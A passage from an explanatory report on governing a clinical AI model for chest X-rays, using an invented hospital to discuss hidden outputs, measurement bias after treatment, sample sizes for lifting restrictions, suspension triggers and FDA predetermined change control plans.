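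A harder problem arises when a hidden output is right and the clinician is wrong. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software in which the hospital anonymised the outputs, reviewed them afterwards and took no action for individual patients. This protects privacy and keeps the model from influencing care, but if the software has found a cancer that the radiologist missed, nobody can trace the patient.

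Doctors who study patients with disorders of consciousness must similarly decide whether to share experimental test results with families and clinicians. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* describes a strong case for sharing them, because they may affect treatment. But disclosure can also distort the study and give families unfounded hope or despair.

The strength of the duty depends on how accurate the hidden output is. In the invented hospital, the model flags about 90 of the men's films a year, and 13 of these show an enlarged heart. If radiologists miss 29% of those 13, the earlier estimate for enlarged hearts in general, then the stored scores flag about four enlarged hearts a year that radiologists miss. To find them, someone would have to reread about 80 films that the model flagged and the radiologist called normal. At six minutes each, this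 would take about eight hours a year, or two hours for each extra diagnosis.

That seems worth doing, provided the rereading comes after the radiologist's final report and the radiologists do not rely on it. The hospital would have to amend R-07, which currently hides the scores from all clinical staff. It should decide whether to do so before the silent run begins.

### How treatment distorts later measurements

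Once clinicians act on a model's output, they change the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. Imagine a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 80 of these and 120 others, and prompt treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations:

| | Without treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
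| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model looks worse because it worked. A hospital that restricted it on these figures would take away a useful warning.

Diagnostic models can look better than they are, because a visible score affects which cases doctors find. By the earlier estimates, if radiologists saw the scores for the men with a high BMI, they would diagnose about 60 of the 133 enlarged hearts a year, including all 13 that the model flagged. A hospital that counted only diagnosed cases would calculate a sensitivity of 13 in 60, or 22%, when the true figure is 10%. Rereading the flagged films would also inflate the figure, though by less, unless the hospital reread some unflagged ones too.

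While the score is hidden, it can't affect treatment, so the restriction period is the best time to measure the model. After lifting the restriction, the hospital could keep hiding the score for a random tenth of the men's films, but these would include only about 13 enlarged hearts a year. It would learn more if radiologists recorded an answer before seeing the score and a random sample of all the men had an ultrasound scan.

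### How long it takes to lift a restriction

The hospital first wants to know whether the model really fails for men with a BMI above 40. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, it needs about this many patients with the condition:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

The number is largest when *p* is 0.5, which is close to the model's overall sensitivity of 47%. With a margin of 0.10, it is 96. Only 8% of the men have an enlarged heart, so the hospital needs 1,200 films:

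| Margin | Enlarged hearts | Men's films | Weeks at 32 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points either way | 24 | 300 | 9 |
| 10 points either way | 96 | 1,200 | 38 |
| 5 points either way | 384 | 4,800 | 150 |

Halving the margin takes four times as long, almost three years instead of nine months. By R-07's review date in June 2027, the hospital would have about 67 cases of enlarged heart and a margin of 12 points. With that margin, it could distinguish a sensitivity of 47% from one of 10%, but not from one of 40%.

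If the model catches 45 of 96 enlarged hearts, then as far as the hospital can tell, it serves the men no worse than other patients. That result makes the longer test in R-07, with 200 enlarged hearts, worth the radiologists' time. It isn't enough to justify lifting the restriction, because radiologists may still do better without a model that misses half of all enlarged hearts. If the model catches only 10, the hospital can skip that test and look for a better model.

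Three similar hospitals that pooled their results could finish in 13 weeks. The hospital can also use its archive, as R-07 allows, if it first confirms that old and new films reach the model in the same form. A model update halfway through would make the earlier scores obsolete, so the hospital should keep the films as well as the scores. It could then run the new version on the stored films instead of starting again.

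The hospital should decide in advance when it will analyse the results. If it tests them ten times as they come in and stops at the first favourable result, a nominal 5% risk of a false conclusion rises to about 19%.

### Triggers for tightening, suspending and lifting

Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend that a hospital decide beforehand how much deterioration it will accept, who may suspend the system and how staff will work without it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations actually monitor and retire models, so there are no proven limits to copy. The invented hospital might start with these:

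| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A software fault makes any restricted score visible | Hide all scores from the affected route the same day, and have a radiologist reread the exposed films |
| An audit finds a leak rate above 2% from wrong or old weights | Tighten the rule to cover men with a recorded BMI above 38 |
| More than 5% of deferred films in a week wait over four hours | Add reading time that week. If this continues for a month, reduce other deferrals or suspend the model |
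| Reviewers miss more than a fifth of 50 seeded enlarged hearts | Review the workload and the wording of the notice |
| More than half of deferrals are needless | Improve the weighing of patients, without loosening the rule |
| The supplier updates the model | Keep the restriction, and repeat the launch tests and the silent run |
| The model passes the test for lifting in R-07 | Show the scores at one site for three months, then at the others |

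Most of these triggers track processes because outcomes accumulate too slowly. Four weeks of the men's films contain about ten enlarged hearts, so a monthly figure for missed disease would vary widely by chance. Leaks and waiting times can be measured usefully every week.

The radiologist on duty should be able to suspend the model at once, but only the owner should be able to lift a restriction. A mistaken suspension adds some reading time, and the owner can reverse it the next morning.

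### Predetermined change control plans

The supplier may remove the need for a restriction by retraining its model on more films from heavy men. In the US, a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, but a predetermined change control plan lets the supplier get approval for specific changes in advance. The current edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), like the 2024 edition, divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

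A plan may cover improvements for a specific group within the population for which the FDA originally authorised the device. The 2024 edition includes these hypothetical examples:

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains ventilator software for patients with a particular condition, as the plan describes | No |
| The supplier makes the same change but judges the results by a different standard from the one in the protocol | Yes |
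| The supplier claims better ultrasound results in some of the children the device already covers, but the plan did not mention this | Yes |
| The supplier extends cancer-imaging software to patients outside its intended population | Yes |

The supplier could therefore plan an improvement for men with a BMI above 40 if the heart model's authorisation covers all adults. If the authorisation excludes these men, the supplier would probably need a new submission to include them, because the FDA thinks most changes to a device's indications would be difficult to judge in advance.

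These plans cover the supplier's changes to its product. A hospital that starts showing scores for patients the authorisation already covers has not changed the product, so it would not normally need the FDA's permission. An approved plan also does not oblige the hospital to lift its restriction, since the supplier may have tested the new version on other hospitals' patients and machines.

The FDA also suggests questions for the supplier's protocol to answer, including how the supplier will detect changes in performance within groups, how it will respond to a newly discovered high-risk group and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. The hospital should ask for the answers before it accepts an update. It should also ask whether the plan allows different changes at different sites, which the FDA's guidance permits. If the plan does, another hospital's good results may come from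 a version of the model that this hospital doesn't have.
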